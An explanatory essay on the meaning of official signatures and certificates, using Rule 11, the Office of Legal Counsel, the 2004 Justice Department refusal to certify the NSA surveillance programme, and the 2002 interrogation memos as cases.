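# Personal signature and certification as triggers of official refusal

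## What does an official do by signing or certifying an act?

In March 2004 the US Justice Department refused to certify a secret surveillance programme as lawful, and the dispute ended up in the hospital room of the Attorney General, John Ashcroft, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bush-era surveillance went beyond wiretaps*. On other occasions too, officials who had gone along with a policy, sometimes for years, have declined to put their own names to it. Their reasons depend on what a signature commits the signer to, which varies more than one might expect. Several people usually handle a government paper before it takes effect, and most of them never sign it.

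### From draft to certificate

Drafting is composing the text. A clerk in a pensions office may draft the reply to a complaint, but the reply has no effect until somebody issues it.

Approval is a decision that an act may go ahead. A manager who agrees that the office may buy twenty chairs has approved the purchase, even if the supplier never sees the manager's name. US payment law distinguishes approval from certification. Under *31 USC 3325*, the official who pays out federal money examines the voucher (the request for payment), where necessary, to decide whether it is both "certified and approved".

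A signature is an official's name, put on a document so that it takes effect or is issued in that name. For example, a bar may open once the head of a licensing office signs its liquor licence. The signer is the official whose name is on the act, even if someone else wrote it.

A countersignature is a second official's signature added to the first, and it may either only authenticate an act or transfer responsibility for it. The Florida Supreme Court's *In re* (2026), an administrative order about court filings, has a signature line for the Chief Justice and, under the word "Attest", another for the court's clerk, who vouches that the order is genuine but takes no view on whether it is wise. Under Article 58 of Germany's constitution, most orders of the federal president are not valid until the chancellor or a minister countersigns them, and the countersigning politician then answers for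 them in parliament.

Certification is a signed statement that something is true, lawful or in order. A routine example is the federal certifying officer, who signs a statement that a payment is correct and legal before the money goes out.

### Why a certificate differs from an order

An official who certifies a payment makes a statement that could be false, such as "The contractor delivered the goods, and the law allows this payment." Anyone with access to the warehouse and the statute book can check whether it is true. An order to pay the contractor $40,000 can be unlawful, foolish or corrupt, but it is not a statement of fact, so it cannot be false.

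Certifying a fact exposes an official to a different kind of complaint than signing an order does. An official who signed a bad order can point to the policy of the day or to a superior's instructions. Those excuses are much weaker for a false certificate, because the complaint is that someone relied on the signer's statement and it was untrue. A superior's instruction may explain why the signer made the statement, but it does not make the statement true.

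Under the U.S. Code's *Responsibilities and relief from liability of certifying officials*, a federal certifying official is responsible for the information in the certificate and its supporting records, the arithmetic, the legality of the payment, and repaying money that went out because of an "inaccurate or misleading certificate". The official repays the money personally. GAO, the audit office of Congress, describes the liability in nearly the same words but adds "false" to the list. According to the Treasury Department's *Job Aid 2*, a training sheet for certifying officers, the liability is automatic, and the official petitions for relief afterwards. One ground for relief is that the official relied on official records and could not have discovered the truth "by reasonable diligence and inquiry". An official who makes an honest mistake therefore still incurs the debt, but the mistake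 is a reason to forgive it.

Orders and certificates overlap somewhat, since many orders open with a finding ("having determined that the building is unsafe...") that is itself a small certificate. Certificates about law are also harder to prove false than certificates about deliveries, because competent lawyers disagree about the law, while a delivery can be checked by inspection. A lawyer who certifies a programme as lawful and later loses in court was wrong, but not necessarily dishonest or careless. Critics have a stronger case if they can show that the lawyer did not believe the certificate or had no reasonable basis for it. A certificate about law therefore works best when it covers the signer's own inquiry as well as the state of the law.

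### Rule 11

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which govern civil cases in US federal trial courts, sets out the most fully developed certificate of this kind. It binds lawyers and litigants, most of whom are not officials, but courts have spent decades settling what a signature under it means.

The current text is in the University of Iowa's *Title III. Pleadings and Motions (Rules 7-16)*. At least one attorney of record must sign every pleading, written motion and other paper "in the attorney's name"; a party without a lawyer signs personally. The court must strike an unsigned paper unless someone promptly corrects the omission. Anyone who presents a paper to the court, "whether by signing, filing, submitting, or later advocating it", thereby certifies four things, to the best of that person's "knowledge, information, and belief, formed after an inquiry reasonable under the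 circumstances":

1. The paper has no improper purpose, such as harassment, delay or running up the other side's costs.
2. Its legal contentions are "warranted by existing law" or by a nonfrivolous argument for changing the law.
3. Its factual contentions have evidentiary support or, where the paper specifically marks them out, will likely have it after further investigation.
4. Its denials of fact fit the evidence or, again where marked out, rest reasonably on belief or a lack of information.

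The qualifier in front of the list largely determines whether a lawyer has breached the rule. A lawyer whose claim fails at trial has not breached the rule if the inquiry was reasonable when the lawyer filed. Richmond (2025) explains in *The Deceptively Simple Rule 11 Signature Requirement* that courts ask what the lawyer knew or should have known at the time and try to avoid hindsight. When the opposing party asks for a penalty, the test is objective reasonableness, and the lawyer has 21 days to withdraw the paper before the request reaches the judge. Courts disagree about whether a judge must find actual bad faith to impose a penalty that no party has requested.

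In *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a lawyer who signs a court paper has a personal duty to check it. The lawyer, Ray LeFlore, had filed papers alleging that his client's opponents forged the client's signatures on a film option. The trial judge found that the allegation had no factual basis and had not been investigated enough, and imposed a $100,000 sanction, which was eventually split equally between LeFlore and his firm. The Supreme Court ruled that the firm did not have to pay. Justice Scalia wrote for the majority that the signing lawyer cannot leave the checking to a trusted subordinate or a partner, because the signature represents that "he personally has applied his own judgment". Justice Marshall, dissenting, thought that lawyers might take more care, and firms would watch them more closely, if both could be made to pay.

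The rule has since moved toward Marshall's position on who pays, and a court must now hold the firm jointly responsible unless there are exceptional circumstances. The duty itself still rests with the signer, as Scalia held, and Richmond still describes it as nondelegable. It also applies to clients who sign. In *Business Guides v. Chromatic Comm. Enterprises*, the U.S. Supreme Court held a client that had signed court papers to the same objective standard, even though the client had a lawyer.

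The act of writing one's name does not by itself determine what a signature certifies. Richmond traces the lawyer's signature to English equity practice in the time of Thomas More, when it certified only that the document was in proper form. The idea that it vouches for "good grounds" apparently emerged in the 1800s. Under the version of Rule 11 that Scalia applied, a signature certified that the signer "has read" the paper, but the current federal text has no such clause.

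Florida's state rule does have one, and on 28 May 2026 the Florida Supreme Court added another. Because generative AI tools produce fictitious legal authorities, each signer now also represents that the authorities in a filing "exist and are accurately cited". The next day *Rules Suggestion* (Barksdale, 2026), a federal magistrate judge's letter to the federal rule-makers, proposed the same addition to Rule 11. Florida's clause falls outside the phrase about the signer's best knowledge, so on its face a signer who cites a non-existent case has made a false representation, however careful the search. Barksdale's draft places the clause under the federal qualifier, so the signer would certify only a belief formed after reasonable inquiry.

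### The parts of authorship

Authorship of an official act has at least five parts: composing the text, knowing its basis, asserting it as one's own, being publicly named, and being answerable for it. A novelist normally has all five, but in government they routinely belong to different people.

For example, a resident complains about the loss of a bus route. A clerk pulls the file, looks at the passenger counts and drafts a reply for the transport minister to sign, which says, "I have looked into this decision and am satisfied that it was fair." The minister signs it on a train, along with forty other letters.

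The clerk writes the whole letter and has most of the knowledge behind it, though some belongs to whoever stood at the bus stop and counted. The minister makes the assertions, because the "I" in the letter refers to her, but she has not looked into any of it. The resident will see only her name. If the letter is wrong, she answers for it in parliament and in the local paper, while the clerk answers to a supervisor for sloppy work.

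Now suppose the passenger counts were wrong. The minister has told the resident something false about the decision, but she has not lied about it, because she took the clerk's word. The clerk wrote the false statement but asserted nothing to the resident. The claim that she looked into the matter is worse, because she was in a position to know it was untrue. Suppose instead that she stops at that sentence, sends for the file and spends ten minutes reading it. The text of the letter stays the same, but she now knows what it is based on, and the claim that she looked into the matter has become true.

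In court, too, the person who signs a paper may not be the one who wrote it. In what lawyers call ghostwriting, a lawyer anonymously prepares papers that a litigant presents as his or her own work. The judge never sees the name of the person who wrote the papers and holds much of the knowledge behind them. Under Rule 11, a junior colleague may write every word of a paper, but the signer must have some personal knowledge of its basis. No such rule applies to an ordinary ministerial letter, so a minister can sign one without that knowledge.

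### The Office of Legal Counsel

Much of the American material concerns the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), a small office in the Justice Department that writes opinions telling the executive branch what is lawful. It acts under authority delegated by the Attorney General. The President's counsel, agencies and other parts of the department send it requests. The Justice Department's *Office of Legal Counsel*, the office's public description of itself, lists the typical subjects as especially complex or important legal issues and disagreements between agencies.

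An opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) separates drafting, approval and signature about as clearly as any government document does. According to the office's *Best Practices for OLC Legal Advice and Written Opinions* (2010), a deputy and a more junior lawyer, the attorney-adviser, research the question and write the draft. A second deputy reviews it before it goes to the Assistant Attorney General, who heads the office, and to other deputies. Paralegals check the citations, and the final version is printed on bond paper for signature. The two deputies and the attorney-adviser sign a control sheet, which goes into the office's own file. The opinion itself goes out as a signed memorandum, and the office's earlier *Best Practices for OLC Opinions* (2005) names the Assistant Attorney General as the signer of its formal opinions.

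The Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) calls its advice "controlling". The President or the Attorney General may reject its conclusions, though presidents very rarely do. Otherwise, agencies treat an OLC opinion as settling the matter. OLC often addresses questions that courts are unlikely ever to decide, so its answer may be the final one. If the President cannot dismiss an agency's head at will, OLC issues an opinion only after the agency has agreed in writing to follow it.

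By statute, the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, may relieve certifying officers of their debts. In 1991 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) concluded that this power violated the separation of powers. The statute still grants the power, but because of OLC's opinion, the Treasury Department now tells officers that the Comptroller General no longer grants relief and that they must petition through their own agencies.

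Opinions also protect the officials who rely on them. OLC stated in the same episode that the department would not sue to recover a payment if the officer had obtained and followed an opinion from the agency's general counsel. CREW (2017), a brief by a watchdog group in litigation against the department, went further, claiming that federal employees who rely on OLC opinions "enjoy immunity from prosecution". That is an adversary's wording, though the brief adds that OLC did not dispute it. Even on a more cautious reading, an official told by OLC that a programme is lawful can later cite the opinion in their defence. The opinion does not protect the lawyer who signed it in the same way, because it is that lawyer's own statement.

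OLC can also give controlling advice orally or by e-mail, so the advice does not need a signature to bind. A signed opinion adds a fixed text with a name on it, which a successor can read, criticise and withdraw.

### The puzzle

An official may know about a policy for years, attend meetings on it, pass the papers along, and refuse only when asked to sign. This seems odd, because the policy is no worse than it was before, and an official who thinks it unlawful had reason to object all along.

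One possible explanation is that an official who goes along with a policy knows about it and perhaps helps write it, while an official who signs also asserts something, attaches their name to it and becomes answerable for it, all at once. But a request to sign also comes with a deadline and a file, and it may be the first time the official studies the matter properly. It also gives the official a veto, so someone who has disliked a policy for years may refuse at that moment because refusing has finally become useful.

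These explanations predict different behaviour. An official who objects to making the assertion himself should be willing to let the policy continue under an order without a certification, or under a colleague's name. An official who has just understood the file should object whether or not there is anything to sign, and one who wants to stop the policy should oppose a colleague's signature as strongly as his own.

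## Why did the Justice Department refuse to certify the NSA programme in March 2004?

In March 2004 the Justice Department refused to recertify the National Security Agency (NSA) surveillance programme because its lawyers had concluded that part of the programme had no legal basis and that existing opinions from the department's Office of Legal Counsel did not accurately describe it. President George W. Bush had authorized the NSA, which intercepts foreign communications, to carry out surveillance inside the United States without court orders on 4 October 2001. The agency listened in on international calls and e-mails when it had reason to link one party to al-Qaeda. It also collected bulk records of who contacted whom and when (metadata), but not the content. Attorney General John Ashcroft had certified the programme for nearly two and a half years before the refusal.

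The main published account is the *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (Inspectors General of the DOJ, DoD, CIA, NSA and ODNI, 2009). The inspectors general, who are the agencies' internal watchdogs, interviewed about 200 people for it. A longer classified version (Inspectors General of the DOJ, DoD, CIA, NSA and ODNI, 2015) was released with many passages blacked out after the New York Times sued for it. Both probably lean towards the Justice Department's side. The officials who refused gave interviews, as did Alberto Gonzales, then White House Counsel (the President's lawyer), but Ashcroft, the White House chief of staff Andrew Card and the Vice President's counsel David Addington did not.

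### The renewal cycle

Each authorization lasted 30 to 60 days, typically about 45. Addington drafted the text. Before the President signed a new one, according to the inspectors general, the paperwork went through these steps:

1. CIA analysts wrote a memo on the current terrorist threat.
2. The CIA director's chief of staff added a closing paragraph recommending the surveillance. The White House had supplied the original wording.
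3. A CIA lawyer read the draft and sent it back if the case for renewal looked thin.
4. The CIA director signed the memo, and the Secretary of Defense co-signed it.
5. OLC advised the Attorney General whether the threat was still serious enough to make warrantless searches constitutionally reasonable, and whether he could certify the authorization.
6. The Attorney General certified it "as to form and legality".

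The analysts who wrote the first memos had no access to the programme and did not know what the memos were for. Later drafters did know, and people in the programme began calling the documents "scary memos". No CIA director ever withheld his signature. This isn't very surprising, since a CIA director was well placed to judge the memo's claim about terrorism, and later analysts described the evidence for it as overwhelming. The director recommended the surveillance but did not have to say it was lawful.

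No law required the Attorney General to certify the programme. Gonzales gave the inspectors general three reasons for wanting the certificate anyway. The NSA was doing something new and needed to know that the Attorney General had approved it, as did the private companies helping the NSA. His approval would also be useful, for "purely political considerations", if Congress or an inspector general later reviewed the programme. The certificate was therefore mainly for others to rely on. Michael Hayden, the NSA's director, took the Attorney General's signature on the first authorization as assurance that the programme was lawful.

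### Ashcroft's early certifications

Ashcroft certified that first authorization on the day the White House briefed him on the programme. John Yoo, a deputy in OLC, had written about hypothetical surveillance programmes, but he did not finish the office's first opinion on the real one until 2 November, four weeks after Ashcroft signed. Yoo noted in the opinion that it had not gone through OLC's usual editing and review because of secrecy and time pressure.

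Secrecy also kept that review from happening later. Bush personally decided which officials outside the operation could know about it. Until May 2003 Yoo was the only person in OLC with access, and his supervisor, Jay Bybee, learned about the work from the press years afterwards. Ashcroft asked the White House to give his deputy and his chief of staff access, but it did not agree. According to Gonzales, Ashcroft called this "inconvenient" but never suggested that it made the legal advice worse. Ashcroft went on certifying the programme and, at one authorization every 45 days or so, would have signed about twenty by January 2004.

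Some less senior lawyers in the department were warier. James Baker ran the office that applied for warrants to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which hears such requests in secret. His lawyers knew nothing about the programme, but the court's presiding judge wanted to know which applications drew on it, so Baker had to ask them to compile information and sometimes change their applications without being told why. He regularly told them that they need not sign an application if they were uncomfortable, and the inspectors general found that he had to reassign some terrorism cases for that reason.

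### What was wrong with Yoo's memos?

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) generally requires a court order for the government to conduct electronic surveillance for intelligence purposes inside the United States. Yoo accepted that the act "purports to be" the only lawful route, but argued that reading it this way would unconstitutionally infringe the President's powers as commander in chief. He therefore treated FISA as a "safe harbor", a procedure that guarantees legality if followed but that the President may ignore. In his view, Congress had never clearly said it meant to restrict the President's national-security searches.

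Patrick Philbin, the Justice Department lawyer who took over Yoo's role in 2003, noticed that Yoo had left out a FISA provision that lets the government conduct surveillance without a court order for 15 days after Congress declares war. Congress would have had no reason to write a 15-day wartime exception if the act did not apply in wartime. Yoo also did not discuss *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the 1952 Supreme Court case about President Truman's wartime powers, which is a leading authority on how far a President can act against the wishes of Congress.

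A better argument might have filled these gaps, and Philbin and Jack Goldsmith, who became head of OLC in October 2003, started to build one. After the September 11 attacks, Congress had authorized the President to use "all necessary and appropriate force" against those responsible. Armies have long intercepted enemy communications, so this could plausibly be read as permission to listen to al-Qaeda despite FISA. It was much harder to read it as permission for some of the NSA's other activities.

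The inspectors general also found that Yoo had not accurately described the scope of some of these other activities. No legal argument could fix this factual problem, because an opinion that one kind of surveillance is lawful does not support a different kind.

The 2009 report calls the disputed practices only "Other Intelligence Activities", but the government declassified more detail in September 2015. *George W. Bush Made Retroactive N.S.A. ‘Fix’ After Hospital Room Showdown*, a New York Times story on the release carried by History News Network, says the problems the department had found included a "gap" between what Bush's authorizations permitted and what the NSA did. The first authorization had let the agency acquire metadata if one end of a communication was abroad, or if it did not know either party to be a US citizen. In practice, the NSA was collecting records in bulk, including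 purely domestic ones.

Accounts differ on which records were in dispute. ABA Journal's *Justice officials threatened mass resignation over retroactive approval of NSA program* mentions both phone calls and e-mails, while Techdirt's *George W. Bush Tried To Retroactively Declare Illegal, Unconstitutional NSA Surveillance Legal* says the dispute concerned Internet metadata. Techdirt's account fits later events better, because the government took its Internet metadata collection to the surveillance court within four months but kept collecting phone metadata under the President's authority until May 2006.

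### Certifying while in doubt

In August 2003 Philbin told Ashcroft that the legal analysis of the NSA programme was flawed but that its conclusions were probably right, and advised him to keep certifying the programme. Goldsmith gave the same advice for the authorizations of 9 December 2003 and 14 January 2004. He told the inspectors general that he thought Yoo's memos were defective but had not yet concluded that the programme was illegal.

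This is partly defensible. Yoo's opinions were still in force, and a new head of OLC would also have taken a large risk by suspending a counterterrorism programme on a first reading of the file. But Ashcroft was certifying the programme as lawful while his own advisers could no longer explain why it was.

Ashcroft's signatures made the lawyers' warnings easier to discount. In December 2003, Goldsmith and Philbin took their concerns to Gonzales and Addington, who said they would "agree to pull the plug" if the problems proved serious enough. Gonzales later said he would not have passed those concerns on to Bush, partly because Ashcroft was still certifying the programme.

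Goldsmith also asked for James Comey, the new Deputy Attorney General, to have access to the programme. Addington and Gonzales "bristle[d]", according to his notes, but the White House agreed in late January. By 1 March Comey was discussing the department's doubts with Robert Mueller, the director of the FBI. The authorization due on 11 March would be the first renewal since Comey joined the discussion, so he had never certified the programme before he refused to do so.

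### The refusal, 4 to 9 March

Comey and Ashcroft agreed over lunch on Thursday 4 March that the programme had legal problems. Three hours later Ashcroft fell ill with severe pancreatitis and went into hospital. On Friday Goldsmith wrote a memo, copied to Gonzales, stating that Comey had a clear basis for exercising the Attorney General's powers.

Later that Friday Gonzales telephoned Goldsmith and asked for a letter stating that Yoo's old opinions "covered the program". He didn't want a new opinion that the programme was legal. The letter would have made a factual claim, which Goldsmith could check by comparing what Yoo had described with what the NSA was doing. Goldsmith, Philbin and Comey did so over the weekend and found that the claim was false.

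Goldsmith told the inspectors general that the request "forced [the Office of Legal Counsel's] hand", and that this was when the "presumption in favor of legality flipped". He and Philbin had thought Yoo's reasoning poor for months. Now they realised that the programme had run for two years without a proper OLC review. Philbin had already begun to suspect that the factual description was wrong, but the request made them settle the question, because they could not write the letter while leaving it open. This is the clearest evidence in the episode that asking an official to vouch for something can prompt them to examine it properly.

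On Saturday 6 March Goldsmith and Philbin told Addington and Gonzales that certain activities should stop. Addington and Gonzales "reacted calmly", according to Goldsmith's notes. They replied on Sunday that they disagreed, and Goldsmith's entry for Monday reads "Silence."

Gonzales summoned Goldsmith to the White House early on Tuesday 9 March and tried again to persuade him that Yoo's memos were good enough. When that failed, he asked Goldsmith to recommend a "30-day bridge", an extension to last until Ashcroft, who was too ill to sign, recovered. Gonzales also noted that Ashcroft had certified the programme for two and a half years, which Goldsmith took to mean that a refusal would undercut Ashcroft. Goldsmith declined. The extension would still have required someone to certify, for 30 days, activities that OLC had just decided it could not support.

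At a noon meeting without Comey, Goldsmith or Philbin, Vice President Cheney said that Bush "may have to reauthorize without [the] blessing of DOJ". Mueller replied, "I could have a problem with that." At four o'clock the Justice Department lawyers joined a larger meeting, where NSA analysts presented the programme's successes. Comey was unimpressed by the examples but willing to concede that the programme was valuable, since his concern was whether it was legal. Cheney warned him that a refusal would put thousands of lives at risk. Goldsmith recalled that at some point in these meetings Addington told him he would have the blood of 100,000 people on his hands if he narrowed the programme.

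Comey, who was exercising the Attorney General's powers, refused to certify the programme, saying he could not support renewing certain activities unless the White House modified them. White House officials said they could not agree to that. Comey's objection therefore covered only part of the programme, and that May the department defended the interception of al-Qaeda's international communications in a long OLC opinion.

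### The hospital

Popular accounts tend to place the refusal in Ashcroft's hospital room a day later. Salon's *George W. Bush's false heroes* (2014) mocked the usual version as a "heroic tale" told "in cinematic detail". The scene was dramatic, but what Ashcroft refused there, and on what grounds, is less clear than these accounts suggest.

On the evening of 10 March, Bush sent Gonzales and Card to see Ashcroft in the hospital. Ashcroft had had surgery the day before, and Philbin recalled that he was on morphine and "almost out of it". His wife had asked for no calls. Comey heard that the two men were coming, had his driver rush him there, and got to the room before them, along with Goldsmith and Philbin. They advised Ashcroft "not to sign anything". Gonzales and Card came in with the new authorization in a manila envelope at 7:35, according to an FBI agent's log, and left at 7:40.

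The witnesses broadly agree on how the conversation began. Gonzales asked Ashcroft how he felt, Ashcroft said "Not well", and Gonzales said that a reauthorization needed renewing. They disagree about the rest:

- Comey testified that Ashcroft lifted his head, set out his legal objections "in very strong terms" and then said that they didn't matter, because he was not the Attorney General and Comey was.
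- Goldsmith's notes record Ashcroft as saying that he was "not prepared to sign anything". They also record him complaining that the NSA had gone beyond the authorizations and OLC's memos, and that the White House had denied his own staff access to the programme.
- Gonzales did not recall Ashcroft saying that he agreed with Comey. He testified that Ashcroft said others had told him it would be "improvident" to sign, and that he was no longer the Attorney General in any case.
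- Card told Mueller the next day that Ashcroft had said he was too ill to decide.

According to Comey, Gonzales and Card, Ashcroft passed the decision to Comey. Even if Comey and Goldsmith remembered Ashcroft's objections correctly, he was supporting a refusal Comey had already made, not making an official decision of his own.

The next morning David Leitch, Gonzales's deputy, telephoned Goldsmith, "yelling and screaming", as Goldsmith put it, that nobody had told the White House that Comey was in charge. OLC retrieved the fax confirmation for Goldsmith's memo of 5 March from a waste basket, and on 12 March Leitch conceded that the White House had received it. Leitch also complained, with more reason, that the memo did not specify whether Ashcroft was "absent" or "disabled". An absent Attorney General keeps his powers and can technically overrule his deputy, whereas a disabled one has no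 powers. If Ashcroft was only absent, Gonzales could at least argue that Ashcroft could still sign.

### Gonzales certifies the programme

Goldsmith took a compromise proposal to Gonzales at 6:30 a.m. on 11 March, the day the old authorization expired. Bush signed a new authorization that morning without the Justice Department's certification, and Gonzales certified it as to form and legality instead. Gonzales told the inspectors general that the White House Counsel, like OLC, advises the President on the law, and that his signature represented only that advice. He would not say why he had signed when the department could not, on the instructions of a White House lawyer.

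Addington's usual text had changed in three ways. First, it now asserted that the President's powers as commander in chief displaced any contrary law, including FISA. Second, it "clarified" the description of the disputed activities to cover what the NSA had been doing all along. According to Techdirt, the new wording meant that the NSA had not "acquired" metadata until it searched the data, so that Bush could claim he had never forbidden the bulk collection. Third, it stated that the Attorney General had already approved the same activities by certifying the earlier authorizations.

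Philbin thought the second change was clumsy but enough to close the gap between authorization and practice. Steven Bradbury, who later ran OLC, believed the language on the President's powers served partly to protect people who had carried out the programme under the old opinions. Comey told a Senate committee that the additions were an effort "to try and fix the record".

Addington had asked Hayden whether the NSA would continue the programme without the Justice Department's certificate. Hayden called this a "tough question", but decided to continue because congressional leaders had supported the programme, the NSA's own lawyers said it was legal, and it had operated for two and a half years with the department's approval. The last reason is strange, because the department had just withdrawn that approval. Gonzales had wanted the Attorney General's signature to reassure the NSA, and Ashcroft's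 old signatures still did so, even though the people responsible for those certificates had stopped believing them.

### The White House's case

The department's conduct looked alarming from the White House. The department had approved the programme for two and a half years, then withdrew its support less than a week before the authorization expired, while the Attorney General was in hospital and his new deputy held his powers. Goldsmith told the inspectors general that it must have looked like a "palace coup" and that the White House's reaction was somewhat understandable. Philbin thought Addington suspected Comey of acting for political reasons.

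Gonzales added that congressional leaders of both parties, whom Cheney briefed on the afternoon of 10 March, had agreed the programme should continue. He thought Ashcroft should hear this, and said that in Ashcroft's place he "would damn sure want to know". He insisted that he would never have accepted a signature from someone unfit to give it, and that he dropped the request when Ashcroft said he no longer had the authority.

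The White House was largely responsible for the suddenness. It had received warnings since December, and it had kept the programme so secret that one lawyer did all the legal analysis for most of the programme's existence. Gonzales's account of the congressional meeting is also doubtful, because Nancy Pelosi, Jay Rockefeller and Tom Daschle, who all attended, publicly denied that there was any consensus to proceed. The hospital visit is the hardest part to defend. By Goldsmith's account, Gonzales argued for the 30-day bridge on 9 March because Ashcroft was in no condition to sign, yet the next day he took an authorization to Ashcroft's bedside.

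Bush's constitutional argument was stronger. No statute required the Attorney General's certificate, so Bush broke no rule about certification by proceeding without it, whether or not the surveillance itself was justified. Goldsmith soon accepted that the President's view of the law bound the department.

### The resignation letters

Refusing to certify and threatening to resign were separate acts with different causes. Comey refused to certify the programme on 9 March but offered to certify a modified version. The talk of resignation began after the hospital visit and spread once Bush continued the programme without the certificate. Late on 10 March, Card told Comey he had heard reports of many resignations. In Senate testimony quoted by Salon, Comey said he could not stay in his post if the White House went ahead with something his department had found to have "no legal basis".

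Goldsmith's handwritten list of grievances included the "shoddiness" of the process, excessive secrecy, the "shameful" hospital visit, and what he saw as lies about shutting the programme down. At 1:30 a.m. on 12 March, Mueller drafted a letter withdrawing the FBI from the programme and saying he would have to resign if Bush ordered it to continue without further legal advice from the Attorney General. ABA Journal describes a threat of mass resignation. According to the inspectors general's evidence, Comey and Mueller never sent their letters, though Comey later named eight colleagues who he believed were ready to leave.

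Mueller told Bush face to face that he was considering resigning. He said that he had an independent obligation to assure the legality of what the FBI did, and that "a presidential order alone could not do that". Nobody had asked him to certify anything, so he can't have been objecting to putting his own name on a false statement. The certificate existed partly for his benefit. Hayden had gone ahead on his own lawyers' advice and the department's past approval, but Mueller wanted a current opinion from the Attorney General.

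Bush met Comey privately on 12 March, just before he met Mueller, and Comey came away thinking that Bush's staff had not fully informed the president of the problem. Washingtonian's *Blissful Ignorance* (2010), on Bush's memoir, found it extraordinary that Bush had gone a week without knowing that Ashcroft was in hospital or that Ashcroft thought the programme was breaking the law. Bush asked Comey for time until 6 May, when the new authorization would expire, and said he would shut the programme down if Congress had not changed FISA by then. He told Mueller to work with Comey on a solution.

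Comey then decided to let the FBI keep cooperating with the NSA. He relied on a one-page memo in which Goldsmith reasoned that the President had determined the programme to be lawful and that this determination bound the whole executive branch, including Comey. The memo allowed the department to follow the President's legal conclusion without endorsing it. On 16 March Comey still advised Gonzales in writing that the department could find no legal basis for some of the activities and that they should stop immediately.

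For those few days, the department's leaders let the policy run under someone else's certificate, as one would expect of officials who object mainly to making the assertion themselves. But Comey had drafted a resignation letter after the hospital visit, and the department kept pressing for the activities to end. Its leaders also offered to certify most of the policy and began looking for a lawful basis for the rest, unlike officials using a veto to kill a policy they disliked. They objected to the illegality of particular activities, and their objection seems to have hardened only when the renewal and the requested letter required them to take a position.

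Gonzales replied to Comey that evening that the President had "addressed definitively" the interpretation of the law for the executive branch. The next day, 17 March, Bush decided to modify some activities and discontinue others that the department considered legally unsupported. The refusal to certify had not been enough by itself, because Bush had continued the programme without the department's certification on 11 March. He changed course only after hearing from Comey and Mueller in person, so the prospect of their resigning is a more likely cause, though neither report gives his reasons. Gonzales, not the Justice Department, certified the modification that Bush signed on 19 March.

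In July the presiding judge of the surveillance court approved the bulk collection of Internet metadata under FISA, with restrictions on how the NSA could search it. Officials told the inspectors general that the government had received all the authority it had sought. Much of the collection that caused the crisis apparently continued under the court's order.

### Ashcroft's "misimpression"

Ashcroft returned to work on 31 March and objected to the sentence in the 11 March authorization saying he had already approved the disputed activities. He told Gonzales it was "inappropriate", and the White House dropped it from later authorizations. In a memo of 20 May, he explained that he had certified the earlier authorizations under a "misimpression" of what the NSA was doing. According to the inspectors general, he realised this only when Philbin and later Goldsmith told him that the authorizations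 did not accurately describe some of the activities.

Ashcroft wrote this after the confrontation, when he had good reason to distance himself from about twenty certificates bearing his name. He had also attended a January 2002 briefing at which Hayden was due to explain to the surveillance court's presiding judge how the programme worked. Ashcroft never gave the inspectors general an interview, and they could not determine how much he had understood. Gonzales found it "hard to believe" that nobody in the department had known what the NSA was doing, and pointed out that Philbin had visited the agency several times to find out.

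Ashcroft's account fits the documents. Yoo's memos misdescribed the activities, and until mid-2003 Ashcroft had no other OLC lawyer to ask. But the account leaves open when he learned the truth. Philbin began warning him in August 2003, and the inspectors general date the explanation of the disputed collection to late that year. Ashcroft may therefore have signed the December and January certificates after hearing about the problem, on the advice of the lawyers who had told him about it.

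The Justice Department's inspector general blamed the White House's restrictions for much of this, and called it "extraordinary and inappropriate" to rely on a single lawyer for the first legal assessment. He also said Ashcroft was responsible for recognising that the programme needed more lawyers and for acting on that need. Without interviewing Ashcroft, he could not establish how hard Ashcroft had tried.

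## Were the interrogation memos withdrawn because someone had to stand behind them?

The need for someone to stand behind the memos only partly explains their withdrawal. In December 2003, when nobody was asking him to endorse it, Jack Goldsmith told the Pentagon to stop relying on one of OLC's two main interrogation memos. He withdrew the other, better-known memo in June 2004, after the White House asked him to reaffirm it. He had already rejected the same reasoning by then, so the request probably influenced the timing of the withdrawal more than his opinion of the memo.

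The fullest account is *Investigation into the Office of Legal Counsel's Memoranda* (2009), which the Justice Department's internal ethics office, the Office of Professional Responsibility, wrote after an inquiry of nearly five years. Its investigators interviewed Goldsmith, Yoo, Bybee, Philbin and Comey. Ashcroft declined to talk to them, and they could not recover most of Yoo's e-mails.

### Who drafted and who signed

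In April 2002 the CIA asked OLC what the federal torture statute allowed it to do to Abu Zubaydah, a prisoner it believed to be one of al-Qaeda's most senior members. OLC answered on 1 August with two memos. The classified one approved ten techniques for use on him, including sleep deprivation and waterboarding, which makes a prisoner feel that he is drowning. The other was a general reading of the statute, and it made three claims that later caused trouble:

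- Physical pain amounts to torture only if it is as intense as the pain of "organ failure, impairment of bodily function, or even death". The drafters took this from health-benefit laws that list severe pain as a sign of a medical emergency.
- An interrogator who knows he will cause severe pain may still lack the criminal intent the statute requires, if causing pain is not his objective.
- Prosecuting an interrogator might unconstitutionally infringe the President's powers as commander in chief, and the interrogator could in any case plead necessity or self-defence.

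Yoo was the main drafter, helped by a junior lawyer who did much of the research. The third claim was added late. In mid-July Michael Chertoff, who ran the department's criminal division, refused to promise the CIA in advance that its officers would not be prosecuted. On 15 July Yoo told the junior lawyer that the memo would not deal with defences or the President's powers. The next day the two of them met Gonzales at the White House, and they then began writing sections on both subjects. The Office of Professional Responsibility thought it likely that someone at the meeting had asked for the sections. Philbin recalled that when he advised Yoo to cut them, Yoo replied, "They want it in there."

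Bybee wrote none of the text, but he reviewed it before signing. Philbin remembered him "churning through three drafts with comments on them per day" near the end, though the changes that survive in the files are small. Bybee told investigators that he read the whole memo more than once, checking its logic, and sometimes looked up cases or statutes.

On 31 July the junior lawyer said that the White House wanted both memos signed and out by the end of the next day. Philbin, who was reviewing the memos as second deputy, told Bybee he had concerns about the passages on intent, defences and the President's powers, but said Bybee could sign. He reasoned that the ten techniques were lawful even without those passages, so including them was unwise but harmless. Bybee signed after 10 p.m. on 1 August, and the CIA had the classified memo by fax at 10:30.

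Bybee signed the memos even though he had read the drafts and a deputy had told him what was wrong with them. The Office of Professional Responsibility noted that Yoo also had the authority to sign OLC memos and often did so.

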